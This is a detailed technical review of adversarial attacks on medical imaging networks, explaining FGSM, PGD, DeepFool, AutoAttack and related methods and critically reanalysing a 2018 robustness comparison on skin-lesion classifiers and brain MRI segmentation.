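# Adversarial robustness of neural networks for skin-lesion classification and brain MRI segmentation

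## The two imaging tasks, the networks and how attacks are measured

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a neural network keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its input to cause an error. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is usually too small for a person to see. In medicine, researchers have studied robustness in networks that name the disease in photographs of skin lesions, and in networks that mark out anatomical structures or tumours in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) ran the first comparison covering both tasks, and found that networks with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images could perform very differently under attack.

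An attack on a lesion classifier either changes the image's single label or leaves it unchanged. Because a segmentation network labels every voxel of the scan, an attack on it can corrupt anything from one small structure to the whole segmentation map.

### Skin lesions and the image sets

A dermatoscope is a magnifier, typically about 20 times, with its own light source. Bare skin reflects much of the light, and the glare hides the structures underneath. To reduce the glare, the doctor puts fluid between the lens and the skin, or the device blocks the reflected light with a polarising filter (Horton, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025, *Review of Non-Invasive Imaging Technologies for Cutaneous Melanoma*). The doctor can then see pigment patterns and blood vessels that the naked eye misses, and looks for asymmetry, many colours, a blue-white veil and other signs of melanoma, the deadliest skin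 cancer. Horton and colleagues cite sensitivities of 85–95% (the share of melanomas that doctors catch) and specificities of 73–86% (the share of harmless lesions that they clear). Results depend heavily on the doctor's skill, which is a large part of the argument for using software.

For its seven-disease task, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) has classifiers report one confidence between 0.0 and 1.0 for each disease, with 0.5 as the threshold. Most networks produce probabilities that sum to 1, and the disease with the highest probability becomes the diagnosis. If a network gives a melanoma 0.52 for melanoma and 0.41 for a harmless mole, an attacker can change the diagnosis just by reversing the order of those two.

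The seven diseases come from HAM10000, a training set of 10,015 images. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) assembled it from 20 years of records at a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, and describe it in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*.

| Class | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Melanocytic nevus (ordinary mole) | 6,705 | 66.9% |
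| Melanoma | 1,113 | 11.1% |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 11.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 5.1% |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease | 327 | 3.3% |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 1.4% |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 1.1% |

A program that answered "mole" every time would have 67% accuracy on HAM10000. The organisers of the 2018 ISIC challenge therefore ranked entries by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class (*Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018*, 2019). Many attack studies report plain accuracy instead, and a drop in plain accuracy on HAM10000 mostly reflects errors on moles.

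The images are also cleaner than those from a clinic. Tschandl and colleagues removed blurred images and lesions without pigment, and corrected underexposure and colour casts by hand. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses of 53.3% of the lesions. The labels for the others, all benign, come from follow-up, expert agreement or microscopy of the living skin. Some lesions appear several times at different magnifications, so a study that splits the set at random by image can train and test on the same lesion, which inflates the accuracy it measures before any attack.

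HAM10000 is part of the ISIC Archive, which has grown quickly. In February 2018 the archive held 13,786 dermoscopic images, nearly all of moles or melanomas. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) puts it at over 1.2 million images, of which more than 120,000 are dermoscopic and public. ISIC counted 549,575 public images of all kinds in 2025. Most attack studies use the yearly challenge sets drawn from the archive, such as the 25,331 training images of 2019 or the 33,126 of 2020. These datasets overlap. ISIC lists HAM10000 as a source for the 2019 set, so experiments on two differently named datasets may share thousands of images.

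The 2018 comparison used Dermofit, an older library of 1,300 images in ten classes. Paschali and colleagues call the Dermofit images dermatoscopic, but Abhishek and colleagues list them as ordinary clinical photographs. The newer *MILK10k* (2025) pairs close-up photographs with dermoscopic images and covers 48 diagnoses, including lesions without pigment.

### Brain scans and the two kinds of segmentation

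An MRI scanner places the head in a strong magnetic field, disturbs the hydrogen nuclei in the tissue with radio pulses, and records the signal they give off as they settle. T1 is the time the nuclei take to line up with the field again, and it differs between tissues. In a T1-weighted scan, the operator times the pulses so that these differences account for most of the contrast in the image. White matter appears bright, grey matter darker, and the fluid around the brain nearly black. The scan is a grid of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. A grid with 256 voxels on each side contains about 16.8 million voxels.

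Whole-brain segmentation labels every voxel with the structure it belongs to, such as the hippocampus or a ventricle. These structures sit in roughly the same places in everyone, so a network can learn their layout. In tumour segmentation, a network can't rely on a typical layout because a tumour can have any shape and lie almost anywhere. A tumour may also take up a tiny part of the scan, so mislabelling a modest number of voxels can remove it from the segmentation.

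The usual public source for whole-brain segmentation is OASIS (the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies), which contains scans of young to old adults, some with dementia. Paschali and colleagues used 27 of its volumes, which the organisers of a 2012 labelling challenge had released. The number is small because outlining every structure in a volume by hand is slow. For tumours, most groups use BraTS, the dataset from the yearly Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge, which began in 2012. It supplies four scans per patient (T1-weighted before and after an injected contrast agent, and two types that show fluid and swelling), with expert outlines of the parts of the tumour. An attacker of a BraTS network can therefore alter four images of the same brain at once.

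### How the networks work

A convolutional classifier passes the image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides many small grids of weights, often 3 by 3, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches each grid. Early layers respond to edges and spots of colour, and later ones respond to larger patterns. Between layers, pooling shrinks the output, typically by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

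Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at 0.1 it is about 2.30. The training program computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient for the image's pixels instead, and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

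Segmentation needs a label for every pixel, but pooling discards the fine detail needed to locate borders. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, solved this with a network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder works like a classifier. It repeats two 3-by-3 convolutions followed by pooling, and doubles the number of channels after each pooling step. The decoder then enlarges the result in steps until it is a full-size map. At each step, a skip connection copies the encoder's output of matching size and stacks it onto the decoder's. The deep layers supply the context (this region is probably hippocampus) and the copied layers supply the position of the edge. A final layer converts the result into a score for each class at every pixel.

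Ronneberger and colleagues built U-Net for 2D microscope images. MRI researchers either feed it slices or replace its 2D filters with 3D ones. Paschali and colleagues chose three segmentation networks that differ in their skip connections: SegNet has none, U-Net has long ones, and their DenseNet has both long and short ones.

### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Let x be an image with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, y its correct label, and F the network. In the definition that Paschali and colleagues use, the attacker looks for the smallest change r that alters the output:

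minimise ‖r‖ subject to F(x + r) ≠ y, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The answer is a distance for each image, and a robust network is one for which the distances are large.

Most later work turns the question round. It fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any one pixel or voxel, and searches for the worst damage within it. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, write it as:

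maximise L(F(x + r), y) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss and ‖r‖∞ is the size of the largest single change in r. The budget says nothing about how many pixels may move, and in practice nearly all of them do. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, every one of which the attacker may shift by up to ε.

Ordinary digital photographs store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attack with a budget of ε = 4/255, about 1.6% of the range, can change each value by up to 4, which few people would notice. A value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

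The change that a given ε allows depends on how the inputs are scaled, though, so the scale needs checking in each study. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example with ε = .007. This matched a single step of an 8-bit image because the network rescaled its inputs; on a scale from 0 to 1, one step is about .004. The problem is worse for MRI, where intensities have no fixed unit and every group rescales them in its own way, so two brain studies that both state 8/255 may allow quite different changes to the scan.

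### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one move:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel moves by the full ε, however weak its effect on the loss. With ε = 4/255, a pixel at 120 with a positive gradient becomes 124, and a pixel at 200 with a negative gradient becomes 196. A pixel at 254 with a positive gradient would reach 258, so the program clips it to 255.

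FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope. Real loss surfaces bend, and the direction that was best at the start may be poor by the end of the step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

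The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to within ε of its original value. With α = 1/255 and ε = 4/255, the pixel that began at 120 stays between 116 and 124, however many steps the attacker takes.

Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Much of the field adopted PGD as its standard test because of this work.

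### What the attacker can reach

Both formulas need the gradient, which only someone with the network's parameters can compute. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. It suits a developer who wants to test the worst case, and anyone can run one if a group publishes its network's weights.

In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the target network's parameters. One type is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a substitute network, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and submits the resulting images to the target. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, networks with different designs and training data often make the same mistake on the same adversarial example. The outcome depends on both networks, so a transfer attack may fail only because the attacker chose a poor substitute.

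A query-only attack doesn't need a substitute model. The attacker sends altered images to the target model, reads its outputs, and keeps the changes that move the output toward an error. Some methods use the confidence scores, while others need only the final label. These attacks often take thousands of queries for one image.

A physical attack does not require access to the image file. The attacker changes what the camera records, for instance by putting a sticker on the lens or a mark on the skin. The attack must still work when the angle or lighting changes, and it does not fit the ε framework well because a sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

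### Accuracy, robust accuracy and Dice

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of the same images that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget ε. If a network labels 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 50 of those, clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 30%, since the 20 images it already got wrong stay wrong. A robust accuracy means little unless the attack and ε are reported with it. Neither figure distinguishes a melanoma labelled harmless from a harmless mole labelled melanoma, although the first error can be fatal and the second usually leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

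For segmentation the standard measure is the Dice score, twice the shared region divided by the sum of the two regions:

Dice = 2 × shared / (true + predicted).

If a structure has 100 true voxels and the network marks 100, 80 of them correctly, the Dice score is (2 × 80)/(100 + 100) = 0.80. The same number of missed voxels lowers the score less in a larger structure. If the structure has 1,000 true voxels and the network marks 1,000, 980 of them correctly, it still misses 20, but the score is 0.98. When a study averages Dice over many structures, high scores on the large ones can therefore mask the loss of a small one.

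Human annotators do not reach a Dice of 1.0 against each other either. In counts from Abhishek and colleagues, covering 2,394 skin images outlined by two or more annotators, average Dice between annotators was above 0.8 for about two thirds of the images and below 0.5 for about a tenth. Those annotators included novices, and lesion edges are often vague, so these figures do not apply to brain segmentation. They still suggest that a fall from 0.86 to 0.83 should be interpreted quite differently from a fall to 0.45.

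### AutoAttack, and why weak attacks mislead

If an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or one exists but the attack did not find it. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the network, so it is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Weaker attacks overestimate the true value more.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how large the gap can get. They combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack:

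- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR is the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the border to another class, as in the first definition above.
- Square Attack is a query-only method that tries random changes and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

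An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published networks that had been presented as robust, mostly using small everyday photographs. Robust accuracy was lower than the published value for all but one network, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. One network had a clean accuracy of 93.52%, which fell to 89.48% under APGD-CE alone but to 0% under AutoAttack. By contrast, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained on PGD examples, fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

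One cause of such gaps is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein divided all the logits of one such network by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and PGD began to work. The DLR loss avoids this problem by dividing the gap between the logits of the correct class and its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so any overall scaling cancels out.

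AutoAttack has since become the common robustness test for photographs. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that uses it to rank more than 120 defences. Some medical tasks require changes to the test, because its DLR loss needs at least three logits, and the targeted version in the standard test needs at least four. HAM10000 has enough classes, with seven, but the loss is undefined for a network that only separates benign from malignant, so the tester has to drop or replace that part.

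AutoAttack needs more adaptation for segmentation, because researchers must first define a successful attack on a map of millions of labels. In *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021) counted an attack as successful if it lowered Dice to below half of the average clean score for the task. On ten tasks with MRI and CT scans, the area under the curve of Dice against ε for the same network was 0.48 under plain PGD and 0.30 under APGD-CE, so testing with PGD alone would have considerably overestimated the network's robustness. FAB found no adversarial examples, which Daza and colleagues suspect reflects a fault of the method on segmentation rather than a strength of the networks. Attacking three-dimensional scans takes so much computation that they ran their gradient attacks for 5 steps in the main tests, where Croce and Hein had used 100. Their version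 of AutoAttack is therefore a considerably weaker test on brain scans than the original is on photographs.

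## The 2018 comparison on skin lesions and whole-brain segmentation

Paschali and colleagues mainly wanted a harder test for medical networks, with security a secondary concern. Medical datasets are small and a large network can memorise much of its training set, so a good score on more images from the same source may not show how well it handles unusual ones. Collecting and labelling enough unusual images takes a lot of expert time, so they proposed using adversarial attacks to generate difficult images, though they conceded that such images "may not occur in naturally acquired data".

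### The images and the networks

For the skin task, the researchers took three classifiers already trained on everyday photographs and trained them further on images of lesions. InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 are deep networks, with over 100 layers each by their count, while MobileNet is a compact network designed for phones. The researchers used half of Dermofit's 1,300 images for training and the other half for testing, with no patient in both halves.

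The library's owners confirm that these are ordinary photographs, not dermatoscopic images. The University of Edinburgh's *DERMOFIT Project Datasets* lists an SLR camera with a ring flash, and Di Leo, Bevilacqua and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Classification of Ten Skin Lesion Classes*, put the camera about 50 cm from the skin. Paschali and colleagues also call the images "histologically validated", which would mean that a pathologist had examined the tissue. According to Di Leo and colleagues, two dermatologists and a pathologist agreed on each diagnosis, so many of the labels may be based on tissue samples, but nobody states that all of them are. The 2018 results apply to close-up photographs, so readers should not pool them with results on the dermatoscopic images of HAM10000.

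Some skin-lesion classes contain few images. Edinburgh Innovations' *Dermofit Image Library* lists 331 moles, 76 melanomas and 24 pyogenic granulomas (small benign growths of blood vessels), so the test half held roughly 38 melanomas and 12 granulomas. Paschali and colleagues tabulate only overall accuracy, and their one graph for melanoma covers InceptionV3 alone, so readers can't tell from the comparison which classifier would miss the fewest cancers.

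Paschali and colleagues trained the brain segmentation models on 80% of the 27 OASIS volumes, leaving five or six for testing. *2012 MICCAI Multi-Atlas Labeling Challenge Data*, by Neuromorphometrics, the company that drew the outlines, describes the full set as 30 scans of 25 people, five of whom were scanned twice, so any 27 of the scans include at least two repeats. Paschali and colleagues split the data by patient, which keeps both scans of a person in either the training set or the test set, but the test scans may come from fewer than five people. They gave SegNet, U-Net and DenseNet similar depths and numbers of layers so that the skip connections would be the main difference.

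### Attacks on the classifiers

FGSM was one of three attacks on the skin networks. The others, DeepFool and the saliency-map attack, search in several steps and stop once they succeed.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change that alters a label. DeepFool works as follows:

1. At the current image, compute every class's logit and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
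2. For each rival class, pretend that the logits are straight slopes and estimate the distance to the border: the gap between the rival's logit and the current class's, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients.
3. Move the image to the nearest border.
4. Repeat from the new position until the label changes, then enlarge the total change by 2% so that the image lands just across the border.

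The nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose one class trails the predicted class by 1.5 and the difference between their gradients has length 1, while another class trails by 2.0 with a gradient difference of length 4. Dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives distances of 1.5 and 0.5, so DeepFool moves the image toward the second class, even though its score is lower. On GoogLeNet, which classifies everyday photographs, DeepFool's average change was about 25 times smaller than the one FGSM needed to fool the network on 90% of images.

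The saliency-map attack tries to alter few pixels, and may alter each of them a lot. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had the attacker choose a wrong class t and compute how the probability F of every class responds to every pixel. A pixel i then gets the score

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|,

provided that brightening it raises the target's probability and lowers the others' combined. Otherwise its score is zero. The attack changes the pixel with the highest score, recomputes the scores and continues until the network outputs class t or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, Papernot and colleagues altered pixels in pairs, because few single pixels met both conditions. They reached the chosen class 97% of the time by changing about 4% of the pixels, or some 32 per image.

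Each attack uses a different measure of how much an image is changed. FGSM fixes the largest change to any pixel, DeepFool minimises the overall length of the change, and the saliency-map attack counts the pixels changed. Paschali and colleagues give no ε for FGSM and no distances for the other two, so the size of the changes can't be compared across the three sets of images.

The 2018 comparison ran DeepFool and the saliency-map attack with Foolbox, a software package designed around a different scoring method from the one the comparison used. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) argue that the most comparable measure of robustness is the smallest change that fools a network, and the package's attacks tune themselves to find it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist published a year after the comparison, also advises reporting the size of the change for attacks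 without a budget. DeepFool nearly always ends up fooling the network it is run on, so the size of the change DeepFool needed is the informative result for that network.

### Dense Adversarial Generation

For the brain networks Paschali and colleagues used a method from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. Its original name is Dense Adversary Generation, or DAG. The attacker assigns a wrong label to every pixel in a chosen set and lowers the sum

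L = Σₙ [z(correct label, n) − z(wrong label, n)],

where z is a logit and n runs over the chosen pixels. Each pixel contributes the lead that its correct label has over the wrong one.

In each round, the program finds the pixels that the network still labels correctly and adds up the gradients for those alone. It rescales the result so that the largest change to any pixel in that round is 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale, then adds it to the image. It stops when no pixels are labeled correctly, or after 200 rounds. Xie and colleagues needed about 32 rounds on average for one street-and-object segmentation network and 54 for another. The method does not cap the total change, although in practice it stayed small.

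Paschali and colleagues left the background out of the chosen set and created three kinds of target:

- **Type A** relabels everything as background, so that the whole brain disappears from the segmentation.
- **Type B** gives a small, randomly selected percentage of pixels a random wrong label.
- **Type C** enlarges one structure and leaves the other labels alone.

They expected Type A to need the largest change to the image and Type C the smallest. The targets also differ in how much damage a completely successful attack would do. Type A would bring Dice to 0 for every structure, whereas Type C would spoil one structure and the edges of its neighbours. Roy, Conjeti and colleagues (2017), in *Error Corrective Boosting for Learning Fully Convolutional Networks with Limited Data*, segmented 26 structures in the same challenge data. With 26 structures, losing one completely would lower a mean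 Dice of 0.86 by only about 0.03. A high score under Type C can therefore mean that the network was robust or that the target required little change to the segmentation.

The reported size of the changes is puzzling. Paschali and colleagues give a mean squared error of 0.004 for Type A and 0.002 for Types B and C, and call it extremely small. If they measured it on intensities from 0 to 1, the scale in their definition of an attack, the typical change was the square root of those values, about 0.063 and 0.045, or 16 and 11 steps out of 255. Xie and colleagues reported a root mean squared error of about 0.003 on photographs. Either the brain attacks were about 15 to 20 times larger, or the two groups' figures are on different scales.

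### Transfer between networks, and the noise control

Paschali and colleagues used only transfer attacks, with independently trained networks as the sources. Three attacks and three source designs produced nine sets of altered images for each tested network. One of the three sources had the same design as the target. They do not state whether it was a separately trained copy or the target itself, but the DeepFool results suggest a separate copy. InceptionV3 correctly labelled 72.9% of the DeepFool images made on InceptionV3, and it would have labelled almost none correctly if the attack had been made on the same network.

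As a control, the researchers added random noise to the clean images. They used Gaussian noise for the photographs and Rician noise, which arises when a scanner converts its raw signal into intensities, for the scans. They matched the noise to the attacks using structural similarity, an index that compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch and equals 1 for identical images. Both the noisy and the adversarial images scored between 0.97 and 0.99. If the attacks did much more harm than equally visible noise, the pattern of the change would have to be responsible.

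Xie and colleagues had used a stricter control. They shuffled the rows and columns of the adversarial change, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. For one network, mean intersection over union (the shared region divided by the combined region, which scores partial overlap lower than Dice does) fell from 65.49% to 4.09% under attack but was 65.47% with the shuffled version. Noise matched to the attack on structural similarity can differ from it in more ways that affect a network.

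### What happened to the classifiers

The table shows the share of correct labels. Each attack column is an average over the three source networks, and the last column is clean accuracy minus the average accuracy across all attacks.

| Classifier | Clean | Noise | FGSM | DeepFool | Saliency map | All attacks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.521 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.641 | 6.9 |
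| InceptionV4 | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.430 | 0.736 | 0.732 | 0.633 | 17.7 |
| MobileNet | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.274 | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.564 | 23.6 |

FGSM lowered accuracy the most, by 19 percentage points for InceptionV3, 38 for InceptionV4 and 53 for MobileNet. DeepFool and the saliency-map attack never lowered it by more than about 9 points on average. InceptionV3 was more accurate on some attacked images than on clean ones. It scored 71.0% on clean images, 72.9% on DeepFool images made using its own design and 73.8% on saliency-map images made the same way. On 650 images, those gains amount to 12 and 18 more correct labels. Paschali and colleagues do not comment on this. One possible reason is that their definition of adversarial examples starts from images the source network labels correctly, which would leave out some of the hard ones, but chance could explain much of a difference this small.

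Across the test set, the DeepFool images mostly failed to fool other networks, because the attack stops just past the source network's decision boundary and other networks have different boundaries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends testing transfer with examples that the source network misclassifies with high confidence. Paschali and colleagues do show one melanoma that all three attacks, including DeepFool, made InceptionV3 misclassify with high confidence, while noise only lowered the network's confidence.

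Accuracy depended more on which network was used to make the adversarial images than on which network was tested. With the DeepFool attack, average accuracy was about 73% for images made on either Inception network and 68% for images made on MobileNet. The three tested networks differed by less than four percentage points.

### The drop and what remains

Paschali and colleagues rank the classifiers by a column headed "% Drop", whose values are differences in percentage points. InceptionV3 fell from 0.710 to 0.641, a loss of 6.9 points, or 9.7% of its starting value. The column lists a drop of 24.55 for MobileNet, but MobileNet's averages, 0.800 and 0.564, differ by 23.6 points. The nine separate results also average 0.564, so the error is probably in the listed drop, and it doesn't change the ranking.

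Ranking the models by their drop in accuracy changes which one comes first. InceptionV3 is far more robust than InceptionV4 by that measure, but their accuracies under attack are nearly equal, at 0.641 and 0.633. The difference is about five images in a test set of 650, where chance alone can move an accuracy near 64% by nearly four percentage points in either direction. InceptionV3's drop was smaller mainly because its accuracy was lower before the attack.

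The drop in accuracy is a flawed measure of quality, because a program that called every Dermofit image a mole would be right only about 25% of the time but would lose no accuracy under any attack. Accuracy under attack avoids that problem, but it depends on both clean accuracy and resistance to attack, so a network that is accurate on clean images can rank high even if attacks lower its accuracy a lot. Choosing a network requires knowing both its clean and attacked accuracy, and having some idea of how often attacks happen.

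InceptionV4 is clearly the better choice here, because a dermatology clinic is unlikely to see enough adversarial images for InceptionV3 to make fewer errors overall. InceptionV4 is ten points better on clean images and 0.8 points worse under the average attack, so more than nine in ten images would have to be adversarial. Even if every attack were FGSM, where InceptionV3 leads by nine points, attacks would have to make up about half of all images.

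MobileNet did worst on both measures, with the largest drop and the lowest final score. It had nearly matched InceptionV4 on clean images, so comparing the two supports the paper's central point that models with similar clean scores can behave differently under attack. But that difference also comes from FGSM. Under the other two attacks, MobileNet averaged 71.0%, slightly ahead of InceptionV3's 70.1% and behind InceptionV4's 73.4%.

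### What happened to the brain networks

The segmentation results are mean Dice scores, again averaged over the three sources for each type of target.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Type A | Type B | Type C | All attacks | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.286 | 0.433 | 0.692 | 0.470 | 37.2 |
| U-Net | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.313 | 0.389 | 0.655 | 0.453 | 40.9 |
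| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.514 | 0.678 | 0.808 | 0.667 | 19.4 |

The clean scores lie within two points of each other, so the networks rank the same whether measured by the drop or by the remaining score. DenseNet comes first by a wide margin. U-Net, whose clean score was 0.001 higher, ended 21 points below it. *Adversarial Examples as Benchmark for Medical Imaging Neural Networks*, a later one-page summary by Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues, reports an "astounding 20% difference in robustness" between networks that generalise equally well, which describes U-Net and DenseNet. The closest pair of classifiers, InceptionV4 and MobileNet, ended seven points apart.

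Types B and C lowered Dice more than their targets would explain. Type B targeted a small percentage of pixels, yet U-Net's Dice fell by more than half. Type C targeted one structure but lowered Dice by 15 points for SegNet and 21 for U-Net. The transferred changes evidently disrupted the segmentation in general, and mean Dice can't show whether the attacker's intended error appeared. This matters in a clinic because a radiologist would probably notice if half the structures were scrambled, but might miss one enlarged structure in an otherwise normal segmentation.

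DenseNet's lead depends partly on which network the attacks came from. When the source had the same design as the target, DenseNet's average score over the three target types was 0.597, against 0.507 for U-Net and 0.448 for SegNet. When the source had a different design, DenseNet scored 0.701 and U-Net 0.425. The gap between DenseNet and U-Net thus shrinks from 28 points to 9 when the attacks come from the same design. Xie and colleagues had found that adversarial changes transfer easily between networks of the same design but poorly between different designs. A network unlike the other two will therefore score well in such a test, even if an attacker who copied its design could do considerably more harm.

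U-Net was an exception to that pattern. It scored 0.434 on Type A images generated with another U-Net, but only 0.248 on those from SegNet and 0.258 on those from DenseNet. Paschali and colleagues do not explain this result. They used only one trained source model of each design, so an unusually weak U-Net source is as plausible an explanation as any property of U-Net itself.

### How much plain noise explains

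Paschali and colleagues argue that noise can't replace adversarial examples because it doesn't test a network's limits. They point out that U-Net lost only 10 points under noise and DenseNet only 1. In their plot of InceptionV3's internal representations, noisy images sit close to the clean ones, while adversarial images move towards other classes. The plot covers three classes and uses FGSM, the attack that worked best.

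The paper's text does not discuss SegNet's result in the same table. Noise alone lowered SegNet's score from 0.842 to 0.595. That drop was two thirds of its loss under attack and larger than its loss to Type C. MobileNet lost 15 points to noise, again about two thirds of its loss under attack. Noise hurt both MobileNet and InceptionV3 more than DeepFool or saliency-map images did on average.

The networks also ranked in much the same order under noise as under attack. The order of the classifiers' losses was identical, and DenseNet was the best brain network in both tests. Only U-Net and SegNet changed places, with U-Net 16 points better than SegNet under noise and about 2 points worse under attack. A developer who had run only the simpler noise test would have picked the same networks but greatly overestimated U-Net's robustness to attack.

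The noise result may be the more useful one for hospitals, because every scanner produces noise, which can worsen the networks' performance without an attacker. The one-page summary also suggests that networks that withstand adversarial examples will perform better on unfamiliar real images. The 2018 experiments did not test this, as they included no scans from another hospital or photographs from another camera.

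### Depth, skip connections and the size of the experiment

Paschali and colleagues conclude that depth seems to make classifiers more resistant, because the deep InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 lost less accuracy than the compact MobileNet. But MobileNet also has a different number of parameters and uses a different kind of convolution, so either of these could explain the result instead. The difference between the two Inception networks is evidence against the conclusion, since the larger InceptionV4 lost more accuracy than InceptionV3 and ended no higher. Later studies examined depth and size with more networks.

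InceptionV3 may have trained badly, which is another reason to doubt the ranking. Its accuracy on clean images was 71%, compared with 80% for the smaller MobileNet. Di Leo and colleagues had reached 67% on the same library using hand-designed colour and shape measurements and a nearest-neighbour rule, though they tested differently. Paschali and colleagues report only one result for each design, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would have changed the ranking.

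They also conclude that dense blocks and skip connections improve both accuracy and robustness. The two networks with skip connections scored two points higher than SegNet on clean scans, which modestly supports the claim about accuracy. U-Net's result contradicts the claim about robustness, because U-Net has long skip connections and SegNet has none, yet U-Net lost more under attack and ended with a slightly lower score. DenseNet did well, and it also has short connections inside dense blocks, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of these short connections from that of the rest of DenseNet's design.

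The brain results come from only five or six scans and include no measure of spread. Roy and colleagues, from the same research group, tested a U-Net on ten scans from the same source and reported 0.87 ± 0.06. With that much spread, the 1.7-point difference between SegNet and U-Net under attack is too small to be meaningful. DenseNet's lead of about 20 points is harder to attribute to chance in the choice of scans, although it comes from a single trained network.

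Averaging over nine sets of images also hides the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends scoring each image by the most damaging attack on it, as AutoAttack later did. That score can't be calculated from the published averages, but the worst single set puts an upper limit on it of 44.9% for InceptionV3, 41.1% for InceptionV4 and 21.3% for MobileNet. The true score would be lower, and a white-box attack would reduce it further. Three years later, Daza and colleagues wrote that researchers had still studied the robustness of networks for volumetric scans only on specific tasks and with limited attacks.

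## Attack experiments on skin-lesion classifiers

Paschali and colleagues tested each classifier only on images that they had altered using separately trained networks. White-box attacks, which use gradients computed on the target itself, do much more harm. In three later experiments on dermoscopic images, they cut accuracy from 85–88% to 11% or less while changing each pixel value by at most about 5 on a 0–255 scale.

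### Attacks with full access to the network

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) asked whether people could use such attacks to commit insurance fraud. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, to tell benign from malignant lesions in ISIC images of moles and melanomas. They then ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, which is about 5/255 if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

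The attack reduced accuracy from 87.6% to 0%. It aimed each image at the wrong one of the two labels, so the network labelled every melanoma benign and every benign lesion malignant, with an average confidence of 100%. Moving the decision threshold would not have helped, because the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that the network scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, fell from 0.858 to 0.000.

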